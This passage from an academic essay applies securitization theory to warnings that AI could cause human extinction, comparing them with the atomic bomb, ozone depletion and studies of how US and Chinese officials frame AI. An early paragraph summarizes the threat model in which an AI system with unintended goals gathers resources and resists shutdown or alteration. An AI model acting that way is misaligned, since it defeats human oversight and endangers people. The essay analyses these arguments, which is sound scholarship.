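The employees addressed Washington, but in September 2026 some state lawmakers called on the companies to pace themselves, in a text published by the New York State Assembly (2026). An earlier call for a ban on superintelligence gave the public a more definite role. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reprinted its text in 2025. They asked that the ban stay until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in." The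 signers therefore included a condition for ending the special treatment, which speakers who ask for emergency powers rarely do. But the burden of meeting that condition falls on those who want to lift the ban, and the statement doesn't require public agreement to impose it.

### A threat with no human enemy

The 1998 definition of securitization requires a threat to survival but not an enemy, and it allows speakers to invoke dangers to the climate or a species. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction can therefore fit it, even though Wæver modeled security on war and much of the danger from AI doesn't come from a hostile government.

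AI also fits the model of war better than pollution does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) distinguishes two routes to extinction. The first is accidents and misuse, and misuse involves a human enemy, such as a malicious group that uses AI to design a pathogen. The second is AI systems that pursue goals of their own. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up with a goal they did not intend. Staying in operation and gathering resources would help it reach almost any goal, so it would tend to resist being shut down or altered. This would be a contest between the system and humanity, even if nobody hated humanity, and a system that had improved itself far beyond human intelligence would probably win. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture an entire alien civilization that thinks at millions of times human speed.

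Governments cannot fight this opponent, however. On Yudkowsky's reasoning, force would come too late once a superintelligence existed, so they would have to use it earlier, against the people trying to build one. He wanted nobody to frame the issue as a conflict between national interests, but his 2026 essay directs the warning to shut down a data center or lose it at North Korea. Bostrom's surveillance also targets people, the few who would destroy civilization if they could. Nobody knows in advance who they are, so it has to cover everyone. The theory's reply holds, since a speaker can securitize a danger that has no human author, but in both texts that discuss using extreme coercion, it falls on people.

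### Reporting a danger

People who issue extinction warnings often object that they are stating a fact, not acting politically. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's living or dying as one "is not a policy but a fact of nature." The organizers of the 2023 statement also presented it as information. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, 2023).

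Austin would answer that informing and warning are themselves things people do in speaking. A report can be accurate and sincere and still change what others feel entitled to do, so a speaker's honesty does not rule out a securitizing move. The organizers also said openly that they wanted an effect. In their preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarized, they wrote that concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult to voice and that they hoped to open up discussion. In their online announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics* (2023), they said they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider respectable.

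But Austin's point alone would make every report of a grave danger a securitizing move, including a virologist's estimate of how many people a new strain might kill. The requirement that the speaker demand exceptional measures prevents this. A doctor who tells a patient that a tumor is malignant has given a diagnosis, and one who adds that the hospital must operate without the patient's consent has asked for a suspension of the rules. The signers of the one-sentence statement did not make a securitizing move because they warned of a danger without demanding exceptional measures, and their good faith is irrelevant. Yudkowsky both warned of the danger and demanded such measures, so his remark about a fact of nature does not exempt him.

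Yudkowsky complained that some of his opponents conclude that the belief in extinction is false because it could justify terrible acts. He is right that this is a mistake. Securitization theory does not support that inference, because calling his article a securitizing move only describes what he asked governments to do.

### Securitizing moves, riskification and neither

Of the six, only Yudkowsky's TIME article is a securitizing move. He claims that all human life is at stake and asks governments to break rules they otherwise accept. Without its calls for airstrikes and a willingness to risk nuclear war, the article would come close to Miotti's, and its moratorium would be a demanding arms-control treaty.

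Bostrom's paper is an extreme case of riskification in Corry's sense. Bostrom locates the danger in standing conditions, such as weak policing and the lack of global governance, and his remedy is to change them for good. The surveillance he describes would be exceptional by the rules of any present democracy, but it would also be permanent, because another dangerous invention could always come. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, so his argument for such a program is conditional. A politician who used this argument, declared the hypothesis true of AI, and asked for the surveillance now would be making a securitizing move.

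The employees' letter is a milder and clearer example of riskification. Its signers blame competitive pressure and missing tools, and they ask for a capacity to govern the technology over time. Judged by its three steps, Amodei's essay is also riskification, although a reader interested only in the outside evaluators could treat it as a proposal for ordinary regulation. Miotti's call is the hardest to classify. He speaks of survival and national security and warns that time to act is running out, as securitizing moves usually do, but he asks for a lasting prohibition, inspections and sanctions. His call counts as riskification because the definition used here depends on the measures proposed. An analyst who gave more weight to language could reasonably disagree, and the classification would change if Miotti endorsed force against a country that ignored the sanctions.

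The one-sentence statement is neither. Its signers spoke of risk but proposed no program of precaution, and they invoked extinction without asking for any rule to be set aside. On the 1998 scale, they tried to politicize the issue by moving it from specialist discussion onto the agenda of governments. Others can still use the statement in securitizing moves. For example, a minister who wants emergency powers over AI can quote it and add a demand for those powers.

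## Earlier warnings about threats to all of humanity

Scientists have warned governments about threats to human survival since the 1940s, first the atomic bomb and later biological weapons, ozone depletion and climate change. The political scientist Nathan Sears compared ten such cases in his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto (2023) and asked why states so rarely do what the warnings call for. He defended the dissertation in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023), a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and died the following March. His account of AI therefore predates Yudkowsky's TIME article and the Center for AI Safety's statement.

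### Sears's ten cases

Sears called the usual outcome macrosecuritization failure. In his definition, which Gideon Futerman quotes in *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on national securitization, someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity's existence and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger." His test differs from the one in the 1998 book, where a securitization succeeds when the audience accepts it. Sears looked at whether states did enough afterwards, so he would count it as a failure if every government endorsed a warning and then signed a weak treaty.

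Futerman lists four of the ten cases as successes or partial successes. The last column of the table adds what states did.

| Case | Outcome for Sears | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Talks at the United Nations deadlocked, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Nuclear proliferation | Success or partial success | Treaty of 1968; nine states now have nuclear weapons |
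| Biological weapons | Success or partial success | Convention of 1972, without inspections |
| Ozone hole | Success or partial success | Montreal Protocol of 1987, later a full phase-out |
| Nuclear winter | Success or partial success | The superpowers cut their arsenals from the late 1980s, for several reasons |
| Global warming | Failure | Framework convention of 1992, without binding cuts |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | Treaty of 2017, which no nuclear-armed state has joined |
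| Artificial intelligence | Failure | No binding international limits on advanced AI when Sears finished |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Pledges that each state sets for itself |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Convention of 1992; states fully met none of its global targets for 2020 |

Sears explained the pattern by the need for agreement among the great powers, which are both the main speakers and the main audience when humanity is said to be threatened. They hear two competing accounts of the danger. In one, the technology itself endangers everybody and the remedy is mutual restraint. In the other, a rival endangers the nation and the remedy is to get ahead of that rival. Extraordinary action for humanity becomes possible when the great powers agree on the first account. When the second prevails, each fears the others more than the common danger.

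According to Sears, which story prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence the domestic groups on each side have over their government, and what the leaders themselves believe about the threat. He studied three cases at length: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

Sears judged that the AI case failed for the same reason as the first, which, as Futerman summarizes it, was that governments had already securitized AI as a means to national supremacy. The public record of those years supports this. In 2014 Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. But governments were treating AI as a national competition. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said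 a few weeks later that whoever led in AI would rule the world. An American national commission reported in 2021 that the country had to be ready to defend itself and compete in the AI era, with China as the main competitor. In October 2022, the month Sears defended his dissertation, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

All three of his conditions were unfavorable. China's rise had unsettled the distribution of power, defense ministries had more influence than a few worried researchers, and no leader of a great power had made human extinction by AI a theme. The last condition is the most open to change, because a leader can change position quickly, while the balance of power takes decades to settle.

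### The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

Some of the people who built the atomic bomb warned about it before anyone had used it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about international control, and they refused. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago told the War Department that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race.

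After Hiroshima, governments quickly took up the idea of international control of atomic energy. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to prevent its destructive uses and proposed a United Nations commission. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution, in January 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such radical schemes can win broad support.

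In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main thinker, reported that inspectors could never police national atomic industries, because plants that make reactor fuel use much the same process as plants that make bomb material. The committee proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspection would then be easy, because any dangerous plant in national hands would be a violation.

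Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead." *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) opens with this phrase. Baruch had added to the plan that violators would face swift punishment that no great power could veto, and that the United States would give up its own bombs only in stages, once the authority was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, with controls to come later and the veto kept.

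Neither side disputed that the bomb endangered humanity, but they disagreed about which steps should come first, and each put its own nation's interests ahead. Under the American plan, the United States would have kept its monopoly while inspectors surveyed Soviet uranium. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. It was building a bomb, in a crash program that Stalin had placed under Lavrenti Beria, the former head of his secret police, in August 1945.

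The United States government also acted on the view that the bomb was a matter of national security. It tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the talks were going on. That month Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. In August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which made whole fields of physics secret by law and barred sharing them even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. So the United States adopted exceptional measures over atomic energy in peacetime, but on behalf of the state rather than humanity.

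On December 31, 1946, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the approval was worthless because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission reported an impasse in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, and five months later Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, explain the same failure without treating rivalry as the main cause. They argue that a claim that humanity may come to an end conflicts with an assumption sovereign states depend on, that time will go on indefinitely. Officials are therefore inclined to "eternalize" a threat, or treat it as something humanity can live with forever. They find this both in the atomic talks and in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. The second case is awkward for Sears, because the Cold War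 ended in those years. If rivalry were the main obstacle, a warning about the climate should have had an unusually good chance, but it produced a convention without binding cuts. On the other hand, the habit of "eternalizing" is hard to distinguish from ordinary reluctance to pay for something expensive.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops, and without it little could live on land.

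Manufacturers disputed the theory. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna, promising research and cooperation but setting no limits on CFCs. Two months later, three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Satellite maps soon showed an ozone hole the size of a continent.

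National interests played a part in the negotiations that followed. European producers exported more than American ones and wanted looser limits. Officials in the Reagan administration fought among themselves, and the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, was mocked after newspapers reported that he preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty. An economic study helped win the argument inside the White House by finding that the skin cancer deaths avoided would be worth far more than the cost of replacing CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had already backed international limits in 1986. American firms expected regulation at home and wanted their competitors under the same rules. The Soviet Union signed after winning an allowance for factories it was already building.

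The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Poorer countries had ten more years, and members could not buy the chemicals from states outside the treaty, which gave outsiders a reason to join. In 1990 the members agreed to end production and to help poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. A 2023 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

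Hardly anyone claimed that the nation's security was at stake, so the claim about humanity faced little competition. No government thought CFCs would decide a war, and a country that gave them up first was not left vulnerable. Once DuPont and its rivals expected to sell substitutes, the treaty also served American commercial interests.

It is less clear that the response to ozone depletion was a securitization. Governments weighed costs and benefits, legislatures ratified a treaty, and the United States Senate did so without a dissenting vote. The closest the treaty came to coercion was its ban on trade with outsiders. Its members also review the science at least every four years and tighten the rules when it changes. By Corry's definition this is riskification, carried out largely through normal politics. Sears's list includes the ozone case because he asked whether states had reduced the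 danger, and they had. But ordinary measures were enough, so the case is a poor example for people who cite it to show that a claim about human survival can make extraordinary measures possible.

### How the bomb stayed

Sears's theory explains why states failed to stop the bomb in 1946 better than it explains why they still have it. Matthew Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, addresses the second question in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears. He identifies two features of nuclear weapons that made them hard to remove.

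When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered all humanity and called for extraordinary measures. Many scientists and some politicians thought it did, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered giving it up to an international body. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies, alliances and careers depended on the weapon. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma: a technology becomes harder to change as its effects become better known.

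The other concerns how deterrence divides benefits and risks between generations. Many people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer but would lead to far greater destruction if it ever failed. The living enjoy most of the benefit, and later generations carry most of the risk. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall had already called deterrence a "front-loaded good" for this reason. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, a president with a four-year term would face a risk of about 4 percent, which may seem tolerable beside the dangers of disarming. Over a century the risk would be 63 percent, yet every president in that century could make the same calculation and reach the same answer. Rendall does not think voters consciously reason this way. Surveys from the Cold War and since suggest that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could kill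 them, yet few name it among their country's main problems, because it seems distant and they see nothing they can do about it.

His conclusion that deterrence must eventually fail depends on the yearly risk not falling too quickly. If the risk began at 1 percent and halved every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 18 percent. Nobody knows the true yearly risk or whether it is rising or falling. The argument about incentives holds either way, since even 18 percent would be an enormous risk to impose on other people.

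Lock-in has also been less rigid than the word suggests. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) lists what negotiators achieved after the larger scheme failed: bans on nuclear tests and on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, and later limits that Washington and Moscow placed on their own missiles. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. The danger is smaller but remains, which makes the result hard to classify as either a success or a failure.

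Rhys Lewis-Jones, of Cardiff University, develops Sears's idea of "existential security," in which humanity is the referent object. He argues that nuclear powers cling to their weapons partly because the weapons have become part of their identity, so disarming would threaten that identity even if it made them safer. Unlike Wæver, he calls the threat objective, and he cites an American wargame in which three of fifteen runs of a war over Taiwan ended in a strategic nuclear exchange.

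He also concedes that security for humanity will come only if states can present it as serving their own national security. The ozone treaty easily met that condition, but Baruch's plan did not meet it for Moscow, and perhaps not for Washington either. His conference paper *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* (2025) adds that pursuing the security of humanity would have a significant downside and a securitization risk of its own.

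### What the cases can prove

Sears had only ten cases and examined only three closely, one of them still unfinished. Scholars also disagree about which cases succeeded. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge who knew Sears, asks in his memorial essay *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether the biological weapons treaty should count as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons program in history. He also thinks Sears missed a good case of great-power agreement, the limits on missile defense. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has ever succeeded, while Sears counts two nuclear cases as successes. If scholars disagree this much about outcomes, a pattern across ten cases is weak evidence.

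Sears's finding is also partly true by definition. He says that macrosecuritization succeeds when the great powers agree that a threat to humanity demands extraordinary action and takes precedence over other concerns, but that agreement is very nearly what "macrosecuritization" means. His finding is informative only where agreement and adequate action do not occur together, as with biological weapons, where the great powers agreed and one of them cheated. His test of a sufficient response is also hard to apply to AI, because an analyst must first decide how dangerous AI is.

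Rivalry may also cause both the national story and the failure. In that case, changing how people talk about a danger would change little. Sears allows for part of this, since the stability of the distribution of power is one of his three conditions, but his cases cannot show how much the story adds to the effect of power. The Cold War suggests that rivalry alone did not decide the outcome, since the same two rivals that failed to agree on the bomb in 1946 agreed on proliferation in 1968 and on biological weapons in 1972. They had less to lose from the later agreements. The treaty on proliferation let them keep their own bombs, and Nixon's advisers saw little military use in biological weapons for a country that already had nuclear ones. How much a state expects to gain from a technology thus seems to predict the outcome at least as well as the words its leaders use.

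This makes extinction warnings about AI less likely to succeed, since governments expect a great deal from the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to uncertainty about the balance of power and the fear that a rival will pull ahead. Under these conditions, Sears would expect appeals to national security to prevail over appeals to the survival of humanity. Even a joint declaration might conceal disagreement. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) argue that the United States, the European Union and China use the same terms for AI safety and risk to mean different things.

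### When companies hold the technology

Governments owned nuclear weapons from the start, employed the physicists, decided what the public could know, and had only to agree among themselves. Private companies build the most capable AI systems and sell access to them, which changes several parts of the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI.

Secrecy is harder to impose on AI than it was on the atomic bomb. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) notes that researchers who work with AI systems every day learn their limits and failures at first hand. That experience lets them test an official claim of emergency, which almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project could do in 1945. This advantage shrinks if the systems come to offer a decisive military edge, because the paper argues that the security framing then gains force regardless of what users have experienced.

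Companies also race each other to develop AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races combine the fears of a nuclear arms race with the first-mover advantages of a patent race. Trust between Washington and Beijing would ease those fears, but companies would still compete to be first. Executives with a stake in that competition now belong to the domestic groups whose influence Sears thought decisive.

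Rendall says his argument "possibly" extends to AI. Many people regard AI as a danger that humanity has to get through only once, after which a system that shares human goals would keep everyone safe. Nuclear war, by contrast, remains a danger as long as the weapons exist. Lock-in would matter much less for a one-time danger, but Rendall doubts that AI is one, because making it safe may be a long and untidy process that can be undone. He borrows an image from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one kills everybody and no one knows where it is, so the next rung can always look worth the risk.

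The image leaves out governments, which can change the value of each rung. Florian Rabitz, a political scientist in Vilnius, argued in 2025 that uncertainty prevents strong international rules while a technology is new, and that lock-in reduces the chance of such rules later, as the uncertainty clears. AI companies have far more customers and investors than the bomb ever had, so lock-in may come sooner. DuPont's conduct gives some idea of what could delay it. The company cut back its research on substitutes for CFCs around 1980, when regulation began to look unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty was in sight. DuPont had another coolant to sell, but a company that stopped training more capable models would have no obvious equivalent unless governments created a market for one by requiring proof of safety before anyone could sell a model.

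## Studies of how AI is described as a security issue

Sears's explanation depends on whether governments believe that a technology endangers humanity or that a rival endangers the nation. Other researchers have looked for both claims in what officials, scientists and companies write about AI. Most use discourse analysis. They collect texts, label passages by theme with codes, and compare how often each code appears and which codes appear together.

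### Twenty-five American texts

The most detailed study of the United States is *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025). It analyzes 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the government texts by searching department websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risk or emerging threats. They started with codes from securitization theory, added more after a first reading, and ended with thirty. "Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, and "risk" was second, with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" had 255.

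To classify the texts they adapted a scheme that Mark Rhinard and colleagues had applied to climate policy.

| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can govern and adjust |
| What the speaker wants | Defense against the threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
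| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precaution, including safety margins | Trade-offs |

The middle column is Corry's riskification, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call it "risk-based securitization." Their claim that AI is undergoing securitization in the United States therefore also covers documents that propose only precautions. Under the 1998 definition, only the first column would count as securitization, and a reader who misses the difference will overestimate how often American officials describe AI as an emergency.

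Government documents differed sharply in how they described AI. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" makes up 10.67 percent of the codings and "regulation" 3.34 percent. The two researchers also counted 696 references to China in the commission's work. In President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and testing, "militarization" makes up 1.60 percent of the codings, "regulation" 20.32 percent and "risk" 42.24 percent. Among the documents they describe, "militarization" has its highest share, 43.7 percent, in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security. Two of the 25 texts had no security framing, including a 2024 speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken on AI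 and sustainable development.

The pairings of codes are more informative than the totals. "Regulation" appears together with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appears with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic," while "control" appears with "catastrophic" 41 times. These texts rarely discuss catastrophe and military competition in the same passage, which is roughly what Sears's two stories would predict.

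Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain the contrast among government texts mainly by the institutions that wrote them. This is plausible but not very surprising, since Congress set up the commission to advise on defense and national security. They also suggest that the president matters, because most of the threat texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk texts from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, and one of Trump's orders, on federal agencies' use of AI, counts against it because its language is closer to risk. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which came between the commission's report and Biden's order, also changed what people were writing about. Twenty-five texts are too few to separate the effects of institution, president and date.

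Scientists and technical experts mostly took humanity as the referent object. The clearest cases are three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, issued after meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. The participants warned of catastrophic and even existential risks and asked for an international system of governance, so the two researchers classed the statements as risk-based macrosecuritization. They listed the dialogues under American organizations, which is questionable because prominent Chinese scientists signed the statements. The exceptions, which put the nation first, include Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" and Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration that called for an end to American help for the Chinese Communist Party's AI.

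They identified humanity as the referent object even in articles by skeptics, such as a 2024 piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that urged readers not to call AI an existential threat. This seems to me a misuse of the theory's term, because a writer who denies that anyone's survival is in question and wants rules for more ordinary harms is saying only that people may get hurt.

### How far the coding can be trusted

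Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's classification of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement is also open to challenge. They count it as threat-based because it mentions extinction, calls for urgent action and compares AI with nuclear war. But their scheme ties the threat column to exceptional measures, and the statement proposes none. They put the Beijing statement in the risk column because its authors asked for governance, although it also invokes existential risk within the lifetimes of people now living. They seem to classify a text by its remedy if it names one, and otherwise by how frightening it is. This matters because the Center's statement is their only example of a threat-based claim made on behalf of humanity.

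Ulloa Ruiz led the coding, and a different coder might have made different decisions. Researchers usually check for this by having two people code the same passages separately and publishing how often they agree, but the article reports no agreement rate or other test. The risk of disagreement is high for codes like "threat," "risk" and "protection," because people use these words loosely in ordinary speech. The article gives its percentages to two decimal places, but they don't reflect this uncertainty.

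The researchers chose government documents that already discussed security or risk, so "security" was always likely to come first, and their figures cannot show how common such language is in government writing on AI generally. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) sorts the goals of national AI strategies from many countries into twelve types. Economic competitiveness and scientific leadership are central, while international collaboration appears in 65 percent of the strategies and national security in 45 percent. National security appears most in strategies from the United States, China and countries aligned with them. Even there, a government that lists security as one goal among a dozen has politicized AI but not securitized it.

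The Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, where both researchers work, funded the study. Such an organization has a reason to want governments to take AI seriously and calmly, and the researchers end by recommending a calm, risk-based approach. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason for someone with other commitments to repeat them.

The corpus also stops in 2024, before Trump returned to office. In early 2025 his administration asked the public for comments on a national AI plan, and the large companies replied in the language of rivalry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI, which wanted a plan that would strengthen American national security, and Google, which described a global competition that policy decisions would settle. The paper doesn't use securitization theory but makes a similar argument, that once leadership in AI counts as national security,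 choices with several reasonable answers turn into yes-or-no questions about survival. The companies used this language largely to ask the state to regulate less, whereas in the usual examples of securitization the state claims extra powers over others.

### Aschenbrenner and the free world

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded an AI investment firm, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, that such systems would soon produce superintelligence, and that the American government would end up running the effort to build it, as it had run the Manhattan Project. He summed up his position by saying that governments should treat superintelligence as a national security issue, that the United States has to stay ahead, and that "we must not screw it up."

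Gideon Futerman's reply, published the following month, is a close reading of this one text. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity," and thought none of the six convincingly made humanity the thing to protect. Of Aschenbrenner's seven uses of "existential," only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to the human species, and three refer to a race with China. Aschenbrenner said the scenario that most kept him up at night was China or another adversary stealing the key models just before AI began to improve itself rapidly. In Futerman's reading, the danger throughout comes from the rival who might get the technology first, while most people who speak for humanity would say it comes from the technology itself.

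Word counts are only a rough guide to whom an author considers threatened. "National security" is a stock phrase in essays about government, and an author can worry about everybody without writing "humanity." Aschenbrenner gave a long chapter to the problem of controlling systems far more intelligent than people, which a count of one word does not capture. Futerman acknowledged that Aschenbrenner seemed to be defending the free world as a whole, and probably saw himself as defending everyone. Futerman thought that in practice this would look the same as defending the United States, as it often did in the Cold War. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also read the essay as treating the free world as endangered and the United States as its representative. Their agreement with Futerman is weaker evidence than it appears, because they thank him for comments on their drafts.

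Futerman's larger claim was that the essay was performative in Austin's sense, meaning that its words were themselves an action. Aschenbrenner presented the race as a forecast, but Futerman argued that a race begins once enough officials believe that national survival depends on winning it, even if no rival is close. He cited American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, a gap that turned out not to exist. He also argued that Aschenbrenner's case against a pause was circular. Aschenbrenner rejected a pause because of the demands of national security, but his argument for the national security approach partly assumed that a pause was not an option.

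The weakest part of the reply is the step from "national" to "dangerous." Futerman wrote that if the national story leads to macrosecuritization failure, as Sears found, then it is "definitionally" dangerous. One reader objected that a definition can't prove facts about the world. The objection has force because Sears's definition of failure already includes the danger remaining. Futerman conceded that he had put it badly and that the definition was "quite slippery." He said the real question was whether the national story causes the failure. The evidence for that is Sears's ten cases, which are few and disputed.

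Futerman's better argument doesn't depend on the definition. Aschenbrenner held that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage even over countries with nuclear weapons. If China or Russia believed this, each would have a strong reason to attack before the American project was finished, while its own weapons were still a deterrent. So the more persuasive Aschenbrenner's essay is abroad, the more dangerous the race becomes. This depends on how frightened governments behave. They might not believe the technology was close until too late to act, or they might negotiate instead, which Futerman thought possible.

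Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept the danger of a preemptive strike, but they also give cases in which a national motive would protect everybody. A government worried about a biological attack on its own territory might require AI developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from their models, or make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, and other countries would be safer too. A government that forced its companies to guard their models against Chinese theft would also keep the models from terrorists. As a precedent, some states gave up biological weapons out of national self-interest before they negotiated a convention. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that whether a speaker appeals to the nation or to humanity matters less than what exactly the speaker calls a threat and proposes to do about it. I think this is right, and it is a reason to distrust any study that only records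 whether a text mentions the nation or humanity.

### China, and one word for safety and security

Most of this work concerns the United States. The main exception is Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), which examined how the Chinese authorities talk about AI. It argued that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. China's historical anxiety about falling behind in technology and the regime's concern for its own security made this easier, and tension with other great powers added to both.

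The audience here differs from the textbook case, in which a government has to persuade a public or a parliament to let it break rules. Zeng describes a government that already has few rules to break and wants effort from people it cannot direct in detail, such as provincial officials deciding where to spend money. He also thought the strategy could backfire by turning the industry inward and harming the leadership in AI that it was meant to secure. In a book published the following year, he argued that economic priorities drive Chinese AI policy more than security does. Both positions can hold if the government uses the language of security partly to get economic work done, but then that language is poor evidence of what the government fears.

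Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that the success of an American chatbot alarmed the Chinese government, both as a sign that China was losing a strategic competition and as a possible threat to official ideology and the regime. The government responded with rules on generative AI meant to keep order at home. The existential danger in this account is to the Communist Party's rule, not to human survival.

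Guo and Zhang, cited earlier, tried to measure how differently the great powers use the same words. They scored how strongly other words were associated with "safety" in official documents from 2023 to 2025, on a scale that reaches 1 when two words appear only together. In the European Union the closest word was "health," at 0.517, a pairing also found in the law on machinery and medical devices. In the United States it was "robustness," at 0.383, followed by "reliability." In China it was "stability," at 0.242. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official can use it without specifying whether the concern is a faulty product or a threat to the state.

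The European result looks solid, but the American one is fragile. The method slides a 15-word window along the text one word at a time, so a word that occurs once falls into 15 windows. Guo and Zhang report a count of 15 for both "robustness" and "reliability," so each word seems to occur only once, next to "safety," in the American documents as they processed them. Their description of American policy as an engineering approach may well be correct, but this count gives it very little support. By the same calculation, "stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese documents, which is better but still not much.

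### Forty-four documents and eighty-one

In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, Jakaria (2025) applies securitization theory loosely to 44 academic, policy and media texts from 2019 to 2025. Jakaria found that they present AI as an opportunity for growth and better services, as a risk, and as something that institutions must control. The coding was "cross-checked," but the article gives no measure of agreement.

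Jakaria's three themes of opportunity, risk and control are hard to separate from how the texts were chosen. One criterion was a balance of optimistic, critical and regulatory perspectives, which are nearly the same three categories, so the sample was bound to contain them. Much of the evidence also consists of research papers about the effects of AI. One of them found that firms using AI grow faster, which an economist would regard as a result and not a way of framing AI as a security issue.

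Jakaria lists risks including biased algorithms, unemployment, disinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. He writes that speakers present them as existential threats that justify extraordinary responses, such as regulatory restrictions. But a law restricting a biased hiring tool is normal politics, and few people who complain of bias claim that survival is at stake. If every strong criticism of a technology is a securitization, the theory no longer distinguishes security issues from other issues, which was Wæver's original complaint about the word "security". The study is useful mostly as a reminder that much of the argument over AI has nothing to do with extinction.

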